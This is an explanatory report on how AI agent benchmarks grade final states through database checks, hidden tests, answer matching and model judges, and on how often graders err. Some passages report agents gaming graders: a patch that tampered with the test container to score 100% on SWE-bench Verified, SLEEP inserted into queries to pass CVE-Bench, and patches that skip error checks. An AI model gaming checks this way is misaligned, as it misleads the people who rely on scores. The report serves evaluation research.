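# Grading AI agents by the end state: tests, database comparisons, file checks and answer matching

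## What a final-state check is and how it can err

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order system. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks plus a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes, and customers choose between models partly based on these scores. An attempt may leave behind an edited code repository or a changed database, which is harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer. Most agent benchmarks grade attempts by running an automatic check on this final state.

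### The parts of a check

Each task starts with a task description, which the agent reads, and an initial state, which is the starting environment, including files on disk, database rows and open applications. A run is one attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the record of the agent's messages and actions, in order. The final state is everything the grader can inspect after the run ends. The grader is the program, or sometimes the model, that examines the final state and returns a verdict, which can be a pass, a fail or a score.

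A final state is hard to interpret without a known starting point. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark of office tasks in replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and similar services. It starts every run from an identical copy of the data and compares the database before and after the run, so any difference comes from the agent.

Definitions of the end state vary slightly. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the "outcome" as the state of the environment alone. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In this report, the final state also includes the agent's last message, because many tasks produce nothing else.

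### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 1001 and refund the 80 dollars she paid with a gift card that now holds 10 dollars. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, includes rules for this kind of shop. The agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and only after getting the customer's confirmation and a reason. The shop refunds gift-card payments immediately. After a correct run, order 1001 has the status "cancelled", the gift card holds 90 dollars, and no other record has changed.

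The easiest thing to check is the agent's final message, which a grader could search for the string "80". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assesses ten benchmarks and reports that GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and Cybench, a set of security challenges, both grade by matching the agent's answer against a stored one. This method suits a question with one right answer. It proves little about the refund, because an agent that changed nothing can still write that the money is on its way.

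When the agent's product is a program, the grader can run it. In *SWE-bench* (2023), the agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem in it, and succeeds if the repository passes a set of tests after the agent's edits. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks include building a Linux kernel from source, also uses tests. For an agent that repairs the shop's software, the tests would create a pending order, call the cancellation function, and compare the resulting status and balance with the expected values. The tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so a function that wrongly refunds shipped orders would pass if no test tries an order that has already shipped.

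The database is the natural place to check the customer-service agent's work. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in simulated everyday apps such as Gmail and Venmo, instead runs several hand-written assertions against the final database, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper about training small models on AppWorld. In the example, one assertion would check the status of order 1001 and another would check the gift card's balance.

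Graders usually check files and application settings when an agent operates a whole computer. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 computer tasks, each with scripts that prepare the machine and scripts that grade the result. According to Anthropic, the grading scripts inspect the file system, application settings, database contents and properties of interface elements. If the shop also wanted a credit note in its accounts folder, this kind of grader would open the file and check the order number and the amount.

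Benchmarks mix these freely. The verdict in τ-bench is a product,

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required information. Either factor at zero fails the run. In one task a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two different choices would save her. The agent passes only if that return is the sole change it makes to the database and its replies contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a benchmark set in working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, match text for tasks that ask a question. For tasks that change something they query the site's database or read the relevant page. Their programs may also look at intermediate states of a run, so WebArena is not a pure case of final-state grading.

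### Why not check the actions?

Some benchmarks compare the agent's actions with a list of expected steps instead of checking the end state. Pysklo and colleagues put API-Bank and MCP-RADAR, two tests of tool use, in this group.

Designers say they avoid grading an agent's steps because many routes lead to the same correct result. The shop in τ-bench has one tool that finds a customer by email and another that finds a customer by name and postcode. An agent cancelling an order can use either tool, and can look at the order before or after the account, with the same result. A grader that requires the email lookup would reject correct runs that used the name and postcode instead. Zhou and colleagues make this argument for websites, and *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which extends OSWorld's framework to Windows, likewise rewards completing the task over following a recorded human demonstration.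 Anthropic reports that, in practice, checks on a fixed order of tool calls were too rigid because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen.

Grading by matching actions can also pass an agent that failed. Pysklo and colleagues point out that making the expected sequence of calls does not guarantee the intended change. An agent might make the right cancellation call, receive an error because the order has just left the warehouse, and stop there.

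The many-routes argument holds only if the routes end in the same place. Yao and colleagues could compare against a single goal database only because they wrote each customer's instructions so that one result was possible. If the instructions leave out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one each time, and the correct final database differs from run to run. To find such gaps, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with few or no successes. Where a task allows several good endings, comparing against one stored ending is as rigid as comparing against one stored path. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. That is the developer's reading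 of its own model's failure, and an airline might view the loophole differently, but the grader could not take either view into account.

Some requirements also can't be checked from the end state. An agent that cancels order 1001 without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules, but it leaves the database in the same state as one that asked. Yao and colleagues concede that passing such a check may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For this reason, Anthropic's worked example of a refund task checks the ticket and refund records and also requires certain tool calls, including one that verifies the customer's identity. The agent can choose its other steps.

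### Why not ask a model?

A model judge is a language model that decides whether an answer or a run is correct. Using one changes how the evidence is evaluated, but not necessarily which evidence is used, since a model can judge the final answer, the trajectory or both. In WebArena, GPT-4 decides whether a free-form answer means the same as the stored one, so "2:58" can match "2h58min". In the refund example, a judge could assess whether the agent explained clearly when the money would arrive, which a database query cannot determine.

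Anthropic says model graders are non-deterministic, cost more than code and need to be calibrated against human graders. Pysklo and colleagues add that they can favour style over correctness. A model grader that sees only the conversation also has the same weakness as the string search, since a fluent false claim of a refund looks much like a true one. Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible and model graders where necessary. This fits the refund example well enough, since code can check the balance and a model can assess the tone.

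### False passes and false failures

A grader that returns pass or fail can be wrong in two ways, whatever evidence it uses. It can accept wrong or incomplete work, which is a false pass (a false positive in statistics), or reject correct work, which is a false failure (a false negative).

| | Grader returns "pass" | Grader returns "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct pass. The agent cancels the order and returns 80 dollars, and the grader finds both changes. | False failure. The agent does the same, but writes "eighty dollars" where the grader searches for "80". |
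| **Work is wrong or incomplete** | False pass. The agent cancels the order and forgets the refund, and the grader reads only the order's status. | Correct failure. The agent forgets the refund, and the grader finds the gift card still at 10 dollars. |

A published score shows only how many runs passed or failed the check. Someone has to determine separately whether the work was correct, usually by reading it, and most runs never get that review. Passing incorrect work raises the success rate and failing correct work lowers it, so a plausible score is no evidence that both errors are rare.

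A designer cannot always reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. If a grader requires the final message to contain the exact sentence "I have refunded 80 dollars," it will reject nearly every correct reply. If it instead accepts any message containing "80", it will accept the correct replies but also "I was unable to refund the 80 dollars." Checking the gift card's balance would be better here.

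### When the check is right and the task is wrong

A grader can read the final state without error and the benchmark can still mislead, if an agent can reach that state without the skill that the task targets. Zhu and colleagues separate the two problems. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity holds when the evaluation result truly indicates whether the agent succeeded. A sound benchmark needs both links of a chain:

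has the skill ⇔ completes the task ⇔ receives a pass

Task validity, the link on the left, fails when an agent without the skill finds a shortcut or an agent with the skill faces a task that nobody could complete. Outcome validity, the link on the right, fails when the check produces a false pass or false failure of the simple kind shown in the table.

Suppose the refund task is meant to test whether an agent can identify the right order from a vague description, but the customer has only one order on file. An agent that cancels whatever it finds will pass. The database check is accurate, but the task fails on task validity because an agent can pass without the skill. Now suppose the customer has ten orders, and the grader only checks whether the number of cancelled orders has risen by one. The task is now a fair test, but the grader fails on outcome validity because it passes an agent that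 cancels the wrong order.

Zhu and colleagues found an instance of each in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. One attack extracts information from a database by making it pause when a guess is right and timing the response. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, but a query can contain that word without the database executing it. Agents could therefore pass by adding SLEEP anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Fixing this required a better grader. Another attack makes the web application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader correctly detected whether the server had received a request, but agents could reach the server directly over the shared network without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers changed the environment to close that route.

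The distinction between task validity and outcome validity is less clear than the definitions suggest. On τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes the tasks that cannot be done. Zhu and colleagues call this a task validity flaw in their introduction, but their findings list it under outcome validity checks. The scores on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, match the findings, with τ-bench receiving 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Both readings are defensible, since a designer could either rewrite those tasks or require more evidence before counting them as passed.

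Zhu and colleagues found flaws in task validity in seven of the ten benchmarks and flaws in outcome validity in seven. Papers on newer benchmarks have begun to address both kinds of validity. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, cites the tested agent's isolation from the held-out test data in support of task validity. For outcome validity, it cites a separate agent that computes every score with a standard evaluator, never with code that the tested agent wrote.

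### A short history

Grading by results is older than agents. In July 2021 *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test is a small program that calls a function and compares the result with the expected one. A solution had to pass all of its tests, as *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) notes. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to websites in WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, and cited the HumanEval paper in support of judging whether the result works. In October 2023 *SWE-bench* replaced self-contained puzzles with 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories. In 2024 Yao and colleagues added a simulated customer and a goal database in τ-bench. The early scores, now of historical interest only, were 14.41% for the best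 agent on WebArena, 1.96% for the best model on SWE-bench, and about 61% and 35% for GPT-4o on the retail and airline halves of τ-bench. Researchers also questioned the graders early on. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published a revised set, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific unit tests among the problems they set out to fix. Leading models have since passed 80% on that set, by Anthropic's account.

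## Checking a final text answer

When a task produces only a text answer, the grader compares it with a stored reference. This is difficult because people write the same fact in many ways, and a wrong message can contain the right answer.

Suppose an agent has to add up some invoices, and the reference answer is "$1,250.00". Four agents reply "1250", "about 1,250 dollars", "1,250 or 1,520" and "12500". The first two are correct, though a strict grader might object to "about". The third should fail because it doesn't tell the user which total is right. The fourth is ten times the correct total. The table lists the common grading methods, roughly from strictest to loosest, and shows how each one grades these replies.

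| Method | "1250" | "about 1,250 dollars" | "1,250 or 1,520" | "12500" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Exact match with "$1,250.00" | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| GAIA's scorer, reference "$1,250.00" | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| GAIA's scorer, reference "1250" | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Must contain "1,250" | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Must contain "1250" | pass | fail | fail | pass |
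| Exactly one number, within 1% of 1,250 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Model judge | pass, probably | pass, probably | fail, probably | fail, probably |

Every verdict in the table follows mechanically from a rule, except those in the last row, which are only the verdicts one would expect from the model judge.

### Exact matching and GAIA's normalization

WebArena's strictest rule, exact_match, gives a score of one only if the answer is identical to the reference. Zhou and colleagues use it where answers have a standard form. For example, one task asks for the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". An agent is very unlikely to pass this check by accident, but the rule also rejects correct answers that don't match the reference exactly, such as "The customer is Samantha Jones" and both correct invoice totals.

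Normalization relaxes the rule by rewriting both texts in a common form before comparing them. GAIA depends on it. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person, such as how many patients a particular clinical trial enrolled, and designed each to have one short correct answer. They call their check a "quasi exact match". Hugging Face, the company that hosts GAIA's leaderboard, publishes the scoring code. It uses one of three comparisons, depending on the form of the reference answer:

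1. If Python can read the reference as a number, the scorer deletes every "$", "%" and comma from the agent's answer, converts what remains to a number, and requires exact equality. An answer that it cannot convert becomes infinity, which normally fails.
2. Otherwise, if the reference contains a comma or a semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. It splits both texts at every comma and semicolon, fails the answer if the two lists differ in length, and compares the items in order. Numeric items follow the first rule. For text items, the scorer ignores case and spaces but keeps punctuation.
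3. Any other reference is plain text. The scorer removes all spaces and punctuation from both texts, converts them to lower case, and requires equality.

The third rule lets "sea gull" match "seagull", an example from a comment in the code. Under the second rule, a correct list in a different order fails, so the question has to specify the order. None of the rules in the published code removes articles, so "the Louvre" would fail against "Louvre". *Memento* (2025), a paper about improving agents without retraining their models, however, describes GAIA's normalization as including article removal.

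In the invoice example, the result depends on how the author stores the reference. If it is stored as "$1,250.00", Python cannot read it as a number because of the dollar sign and the comma. The scorer then splits it at the comma into a list of two items, "$1" and "250.00", and fails the answer "1250" because it has only one item. If the reference is stored as 1250, the same scorer passes both "1250" and "$1,250.00". It still fails "about 1,250 dollars" because the words prevent the conversion to a number. Mialon and colleagues store the amount as a plain number in their own worked example, which asks for a restaurant chain's food sales in dollars. The reference is 89706.00, and GPT-4's answer of "$89706.00" passes.

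Another of the paper's printed examples fails a correct answer that follows the formatting instructions and passes one that ignores the instruction about commas. The question asks which astronaut of a certain group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The answer must separate the name from the number with a semicolon and use commas as thousands separators, which gives "White; 5,876". The reference is "White; 5876", without the comma. The scorer splits at commas as well as semicolons, so it counts three items in the answer and two in the reference, and returns a fail.

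The number rule is also lenient in some cases. One question asks how far the butterfat content of ice cream is above or below a federal standard, "as + or - a number", and the reference is "+4.6". Python converts this to 4.6, so the answer "4.6" passes even though it leaves out the direction. If the reference is 1250, the answer "12,50" passes too, although in much of Europe that means twelve and a half. If a reference were the word "infinity", every non-numeric answer would match it.

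These cases come from reading the code, which cannot show how many real verdicts they change. They matter more as scores rise. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a top score of 93.36%, in an entry dated June 2026, on the 300 test questions whose answers are private. That score leaves about 20 failures, and a few formatting faults would be a noticeable share of them.

Also, not all GAIA scores come from this scorer. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, documents a GAIA grader that uses normalized matching with a model as a fallback. If the fallback is used only on answers that failed to match, it can only turn fails into passes, so scores would be at least as high as with matching alone on the same answers.

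### Required substrings

Agents often answer in full sentences, and a grader that compares whole texts rejects most of these answers. WebArena's must_include gives a score of one to any answer that contains the reference. One task is to find the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number. Zhou and colleagues require the answer to contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", but the agent may put any words around them. τ-bench similarly checks that the agent's replies contain strings such as "54.04".

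The errors depend on the search string. Searching for the full reference "$1,250.00" rejects all four invoice answers. Searching for "1,250" accepts the second answer but also the hedge, and rejects "1250" because it has no comma. Searching for "1250" accepts the plain number but also "12500", which contains it. Deleting commas from the answers before searching for "1250" is worse, because all four answers then pass.

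A designer can exclude "12500" by requiring that no digit follow the match. An answer that hedges by listing several candidates is harder to exclude, because a substring check ignores the rest of the answer. An agent that lists every customer in the shop would pass a search for one customer's name. Training an agent against such a grader rewards it for listing candidates instead of choosing one.

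Restricting the position of the match helps a little. The documentation for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one scorer that looks for the target anywhere in the output and another that checks a fixed position, by default the end. With the target "1,250", the second scorer rejects "1,250 or 1,520" but accepts "1,520 or 1,250".

Substring checks also don't test how facts relate to each other. One WebArena task asks for the walking time and the driving time between two places, with reference values of 2 hours 58 minutes and 21 minutes. An answer that swaps the two times would still pass a substring check, because it contains both strings. Zhou and colleagues use a model to grade this task for that reason.

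### Numeric tolerance

A grader that treats the answer as a number can avoid several of these problems. It has to extract the number from the text, and then decide how close is close enough. If *a* is the agent's number and *r* the reference, an absolute tolerance accepts the answer when

|a − r| ≤ ε,

and a relative tolerance accepts it when

|a − r| ≤ δ × |r|.

In the invoice table, δ is 0.01, so any total from 1,237.50 to 1,262.50 passes. The hedged answer "1,250 or 1,520" fails only because the rule also requires exactly one number. A grader that checked only the first number would pass it, and one that checked only the last would fail it because 1,520 is out of range, rather than because it gives two numbers.

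GAIA's scorer has no tolerance, but its questions specify how to round, for instance to one decimal place or to the nearest minute. The butterfat answer is 4.6, so an agent that calculates any value between 4.55 and 4.65 passes if it rounds as instructed, but fails if it reports "4.62". When a task doesn't specify rounding, a grader without tolerance can reject correct work, as happened in a case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

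The right tolerance depends on what the number measures. For a simulation or a measurement, 5% may be generous or strict, depending on the noise. It is far too loose for an invoice, where it would accept a total of 1,200 dollars instead of 1,250 from an agent that overlooked a 50-dollar item. It is also too loose for counts and dates. The clinical trial in GAIA's question enrolled 90 patients, and a 5% tolerance would accept any whole number from 86 to 94. If the answer is the year 2022, it would accept any year from 1921 to 2123. When the reference answer is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only an exact match. A benchmark that applies one tolerance to every numeric answer will grade some of them wrongly, so its author has to set the tolerance for each question, or at least for each type of quantity.

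### Model judges

None of these rules can recognize a paraphrase that its author did not foresee. WebArena handles such paraphrases with fuzzy_match, its GPT-4 judge, which Zhou and colleagues found nearly perfect at this job in their own check. *Memento* criticizes exact matching in general for overlooking the diversity of expression, and it uses F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, on three other question sets. F1 is a weak remedy for short factual answers, because a sentence with one wrong digit shares nearly all its words with the right one, while a competent judge should notice the error.

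Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA to avoid model judges. They argue that a judge must be stronger than the model under test, so no judge can assess a new best model, and that judges have subtle biases, such as preferring the first option presented. The first argument is strong when the judge must work out for itself whether an answer is right. It is weaker when the judge is given the reference answer, because recognizing the same travel time written in two ways takes much less ability than planning the route.

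Model judges make elementary mistakes even when given the reference answer. The answer to one WebArena task was "63 minutes", but the benchmark passed an agent that wrote "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang's post about the checklist of Zhu and colleagues, attributes this false pass to the model judge. The post estimates that string matching and the judge together misstate agents' success rates on WebArena by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

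*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge of this kind more systematically. The judge, a single model, grades every task in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of how well agents use real external tools. It compares the agent's answer with a list of short factual claims. The researchers took 500 tasks and gave the judge inputs whose correct verdict they knew. The judge's prompt sets a numeric tolerance of 5%, so they included values just inside and just outside it.

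| Input to the judge | Right result | Tasks with the wrong result, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | accept every claim | 25 |
| The same input twice, at temperature zero | same verdict both times | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | reject | 40 |

The 72 changed verdicts are surprising because temperature zero removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. They also make the other rows harder to interpret. A judge that changes its verdict on 14% of tasks when nothing has changed will reject some paraphrases by chance. It also rejected at least one claim on 25 tasks even when the answer repeated the reference exactly. Paraphrasing itself may therefore have affected fewer than 47 tasks.

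The two numeric tests are deliberately hard because they use values one percentage point either side of the limit. Real answers are more often exactly right or far off, so ordinary runs should not produce errors at these rates. The tests still show that the judge fails to apply the tolerance in its own prompt. Once a program or a model had extracted the number, one line of code would apply the tolerance without error. Zhang and colleagues have an interest in finding faults in official graders because their paper presents a method for generating new graders, but each count comes from running an input through the real judge.

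The choice of judge also affects the score. ddkang's estimate and Zhou and colleagues' check both concern WebArena's own setup, but WebArena's matching rules are not always used with the same judge. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the documentation of a grader for a related set of web tasks, describes these rules with GPT-4o as the judge. Browser Use, a company that makes browser agents, gave identical runs to several judges and got success rates from 62.5% to 83.7%, according to its post *benchmark behind the benchmark*. Those judges assessed long trajectories, which is harder than comparing two short answers, so the spread would probably be smaller for answer matching.

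For some questions, a judge is still the only automatic option. One WebArena task asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. Two good answers may share hardly any sentences, so no list of required strings could accept both while rejecting a bad summary. A benchmark author can accept the judge's errors, pay people to grade, or ask a different question.

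### Typed answers in WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, a revision of WebArena hosted by the software company ServiceNow, audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. According to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, people reviewed every task, reference answer and evaluator by hand. The new version uses neither substring matching nor a model judge.

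ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* now requires the agent to return its answer in JSON, a text format for labelled data, instead of a free sentence. One field is for the type of operation the agent performed, a status field is for whether it succeeded or which error it met, and a third lists the retrieved data. The status field replaces the catch-all reply "N/A" for tasks that the agent cannot complete.

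The grader parses this record and makes a typed comparison of each value, which means converting it and the expected value to the same type, such as a number, before testing whether they are equal. In the invoice example, if the field holds one number, the grader would accept 1250 and reject 12500. The hedge would fail because "1,250 or 1,520" is not a number. An agent that would otherwise answer "about 1,250 dollars" would have to write only 1250. The grader no longer has to pick the answer out of a sentence, because the agent has marked it.

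ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two ways the makers rewrote tasks to make this possible. One was to add the answer format to the instructions when the answer already had a natural structure. In Task 107, the agent must find the number of successful orders in each month from May to December 2022, and the instructions now specify a list of objects, each with a "month" and a "count" field. These typed records let the grader check each count against its month, which it couldn't do by searching for eight separate numbers.

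ServiceNow rewrote questions that were too open for a structured answer. The task about a product's main criticisms became a request to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. Code can check that list exactly, but the agent no longer has to read the reviews and judge which complaints matter, and a three-star review with a serious complaint is left out. ServiceNow describes the change as a shift from subjective summarization to objective retrieval. The task therefore no longer tests summarizing, which may be the skill that a shop owner wanted.

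*WebArena Verified* reports in its abstract that, with these changes, false failures fell by "approximately 11%" for the one baseline agent evaluated. It does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a fall of 11 percentage points. Suppose an agent does 400 of the 812 tasks correctly and the old grader wrongly fails 80 of those, or 20%. A relative reduction of 11% would correct about 9 verdicts and raise the agent's success rate by roughly 1 point. A fall of 11 points, from 20% to 9%, would correct 44 verdicts and raise it by more than 5 points. ddkang's range of 1.6 to 5.2 points for WebArena's total error does not show which reading is right, since in this invented example one increase is just below the range and the other just above it.

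On either reading, the figure measures the effect of the whole revision, not just typed matching. The revision also changed instructions, reference answers and the checks on the websites' data, and any of these could have turned a false failure into a pass. To measure the effect of typed matching alone, someone would have to apply the old and new matching rules to the same answers with everything else fixed. The abstract also gives no figure for false passes, where dropping substring matching should help most.

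Scores reported under one benchmark's name can come from different graders. To address this, each result file records the benchmark's version and checksums of the evaluator and the task data, according to ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Two teams can compare these records to confirm that the same grader produced their scores.

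### The cost of a fixed format

Requiring a specific answer format leaves the grader with less to do and the agent with more. GAIA's prompt instructs the agent to end with a marked final answer. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers in that answer should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations. An agent that finds the right museum but writes "the Louvre" instead of "Louvre" fails because of the article.

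Mialon and colleagues defended such rules in 2023 by saying that GPT-4 follows them easily, and ServiceNow says that modern models rarely struggle to produce valid JSON. Both claims are plausible, but neither covers the whole risk, because a record can be valid JSON and still not match. Task 107, for example, does not specify whether to write May as "May", "05" or "2022-05", so the comparator has to treat these as equal or some correct agents will fail. GAIA's astronaut question is worse because the agent that follows the instructions most carefully fails.

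Specifying an answer format can also help the agent. If the task asks for a month and a count for each item, an agent that would otherwise have reported a single total for the period has a hint that it misread the task. Scores on the original and revised WebArena tasks are not directly comparable, both for this reason and because the grader changed.

Whether a grader should require a particular format depends on who will use the answer. "About 1,250 dollars" is fine if a person reads it, but it is a failure if the output goes straight into accounting software that cannot read it. Many question-answering benchmarks are meant to measure how well an agent finds and combines information, and they require a format only to make grading easier.

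Teams that submit to GAIA can fix some formatting errors themselves. They upload a file of answers, and Hugging Face only advises them to use the standard prompt, so a team can add a final step that rewrites each answer in the expected form. The score then measures the agent and the rewriting step together. A more informative approach is to grade the answers strictly, have a judge regrade only the failures, and have a person read the ones the judge accepts. These include the answers that failed on form alone and any wrong answers the judge accepted by mistake. On a test of GAIA's size, there should be few enough to read in an afternoon.

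## Grading code with hidden tests, and why wrong patches pass

Benchmarks usually grade an agent's code by running it against hidden tests, which the agent never sees. SWE-bench takes these tests from the developers who originally fixed the same problem. Several studies have since measured how often wrong patches pass such tests.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, that the developers of a Python project have already resolved. They did so in a pull request, a set of proposed changes that contains the fix and new or edited tests for it. SWE-bench uses the fix as the reference solution, called the gold patch (a patch is a list of edits to files), and the tests as the hidden tests. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce its own patch.

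The benchmark keeps two lists of tests for each task, which Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe. FAIL_TO_PASS lists the tests that fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, so they show whether the issue is gone. PASS_TO_PASS lists tests that pass both before and after, so they show whether existing behaviour still works. Grading then takes six steps:

1. Start from the repository as it stood before the fix.
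2. Apply the agent's patch.
3. Apply the test changes from the developers' pull request.
4. Run the test files that the pull request changed, and save the log.
5. Look up the result of each listed test in the log.
6. Return a pass if every test on both lists passed, and a fail otherwise.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one test on the second list scores the same as an empty patch.

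The fourth step leaves a gap because the grader ignores every test file that the pull request left unchanged (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). The PASS_TO_PASS list therefore protects old behaviour only if the tests for that behaviour are in a changed file, and a patch can break anything else in the project and still pass.

In the fifth step, SWE-bench reads the log with a short program for each repository. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these programs misread entries that run over two lines. In one Django task, the list of tests that must keep passing includes "Regression for #9362", which is a test's description, not its name. The researchers repaired the programs and found faulty lists in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the lists exposed 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted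 as passing.

A patch can also interfere with the grading. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks. The patch could modify the container (an isolated software environment) where the tests ran, and the grader accepted whatever output came back. The wrong patches in the rest of this section are ordinary attempts at the task.

### Why a wrong patch can pass

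A test checks only the inputs it tries. Developers who add tests to a pull request usually write them for one fix, whose code they can see. They test the reported case and perhaps a few similar ones, and otherwise rely on their understanding of the change and on code review. On the benchmark, nobody reviews the agent's patch. It may change different lines or use a different method, and so fail on inputs that developers had no reason to test because the human fix did not put them at risk.

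Yu and colleagues describe such a case from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asks for it to handle missing data. The hidden test uses data with missing values in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two columns differ in length. The invented data below show what happens.

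| Data | x | y | Agent's patch | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in both columns, as in the hidden test | 1, –, 3, 4 | 2, –, 6, 8 | Three values remain in each column, so it fits a curve | Fit a curve to the three complete pairs |
| A gap in x only | 1, –, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 6, 8 | Three x values and four y values remain, so it raises an error | Fit a curve to the three complete pairs |

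The original tests did not cover the input in the second row. Real data often lack one measurement but not the other, and the issue plainly covers this case. When the researchers added a test with a gap only in x, the human fix passed and the agent's patch failed.

Other wrong patches remove an error by skipping the check that raised it. In a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with evaluation turned off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even when the coordinates were real. The patch from an agent called CodeStory skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the reported error and passes the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues give an input missing from the tests, Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False), where I is the imaginary unit. SymPy should reject this point, and does with the human fix, but creates it with the agent's patch.

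### How often it happens

UTBoost searches for such gaps by having GPT-4o write more tests. The model reads the issue, the repository's layout and the existing tests, then chooses where to add new ones. Yu and colleagues sampled many versions of the new tests, mostly at high temperature for variety. They ran these tests on the human fix and on every agent patch that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

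They found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. Together, the new tests and repaired log readers removed 169 passes and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard. Amazon's agent, in first place, lost seven tasks and the runner-up, devlo, lost three, leaving them tied at 53.6%.

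The 26 tasks are only those where this method could find test gaps. UTBoost compares the human fix with patches that agents have already submitted, so it cannot find gaps in the 18% of tasks that no agent had solved. It also misses a gap if no submitted patch passes because of it.

Wang and colleagues examined the 877 passing patches that three agents produced on SWE-bench Verified. They first closed the gap in the fourth grading step by running all of each project's test files. This alone showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong and lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. In one Django task, the agent's patch wrote session data in an older format that the existing decoder apparently could not read. The test for the decoder was in a file that SWE-bench does not run. Running every file is an easy improvement, but some developer tests check only coding conventions,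 such as whether lines end in stray spaces, and the researchers had to exclude those failures.

They then compared each patch with the human fix using PatchDiff, a tool they built to find inputs on which two patches behave differently. PatchDiff traces which functions call the changed code, gives a language model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes under one and fails under the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

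A patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong, so the researchers read a sample of 77 such patches. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify how the program should behave in the relevant case. The paper's figure of 28.6% incorrect is 22 out of these 77, not a share of all passing patches.

An estimated 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. Applying the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 divergent patches gives about 74 wrong patches. PatchDiff missed another 23 that the full set of developer tests caught, which brings the total to 97 of the 877 passing patches. The agents' scores averaged 58.5%, so wrong patches inflated them by about 6.4 points, according to the body of the paper (the abstract gives 6.2). The estimate counts all the undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the share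 of wrong patches would be about 31%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a later project with the same lead author as UTBoost, had a model invent wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. The process has two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes extra tests from the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and loosens any that depend on details of the human fix. A program works out which lines of code the fix affects, and the model adds tests for any that no test has reached.
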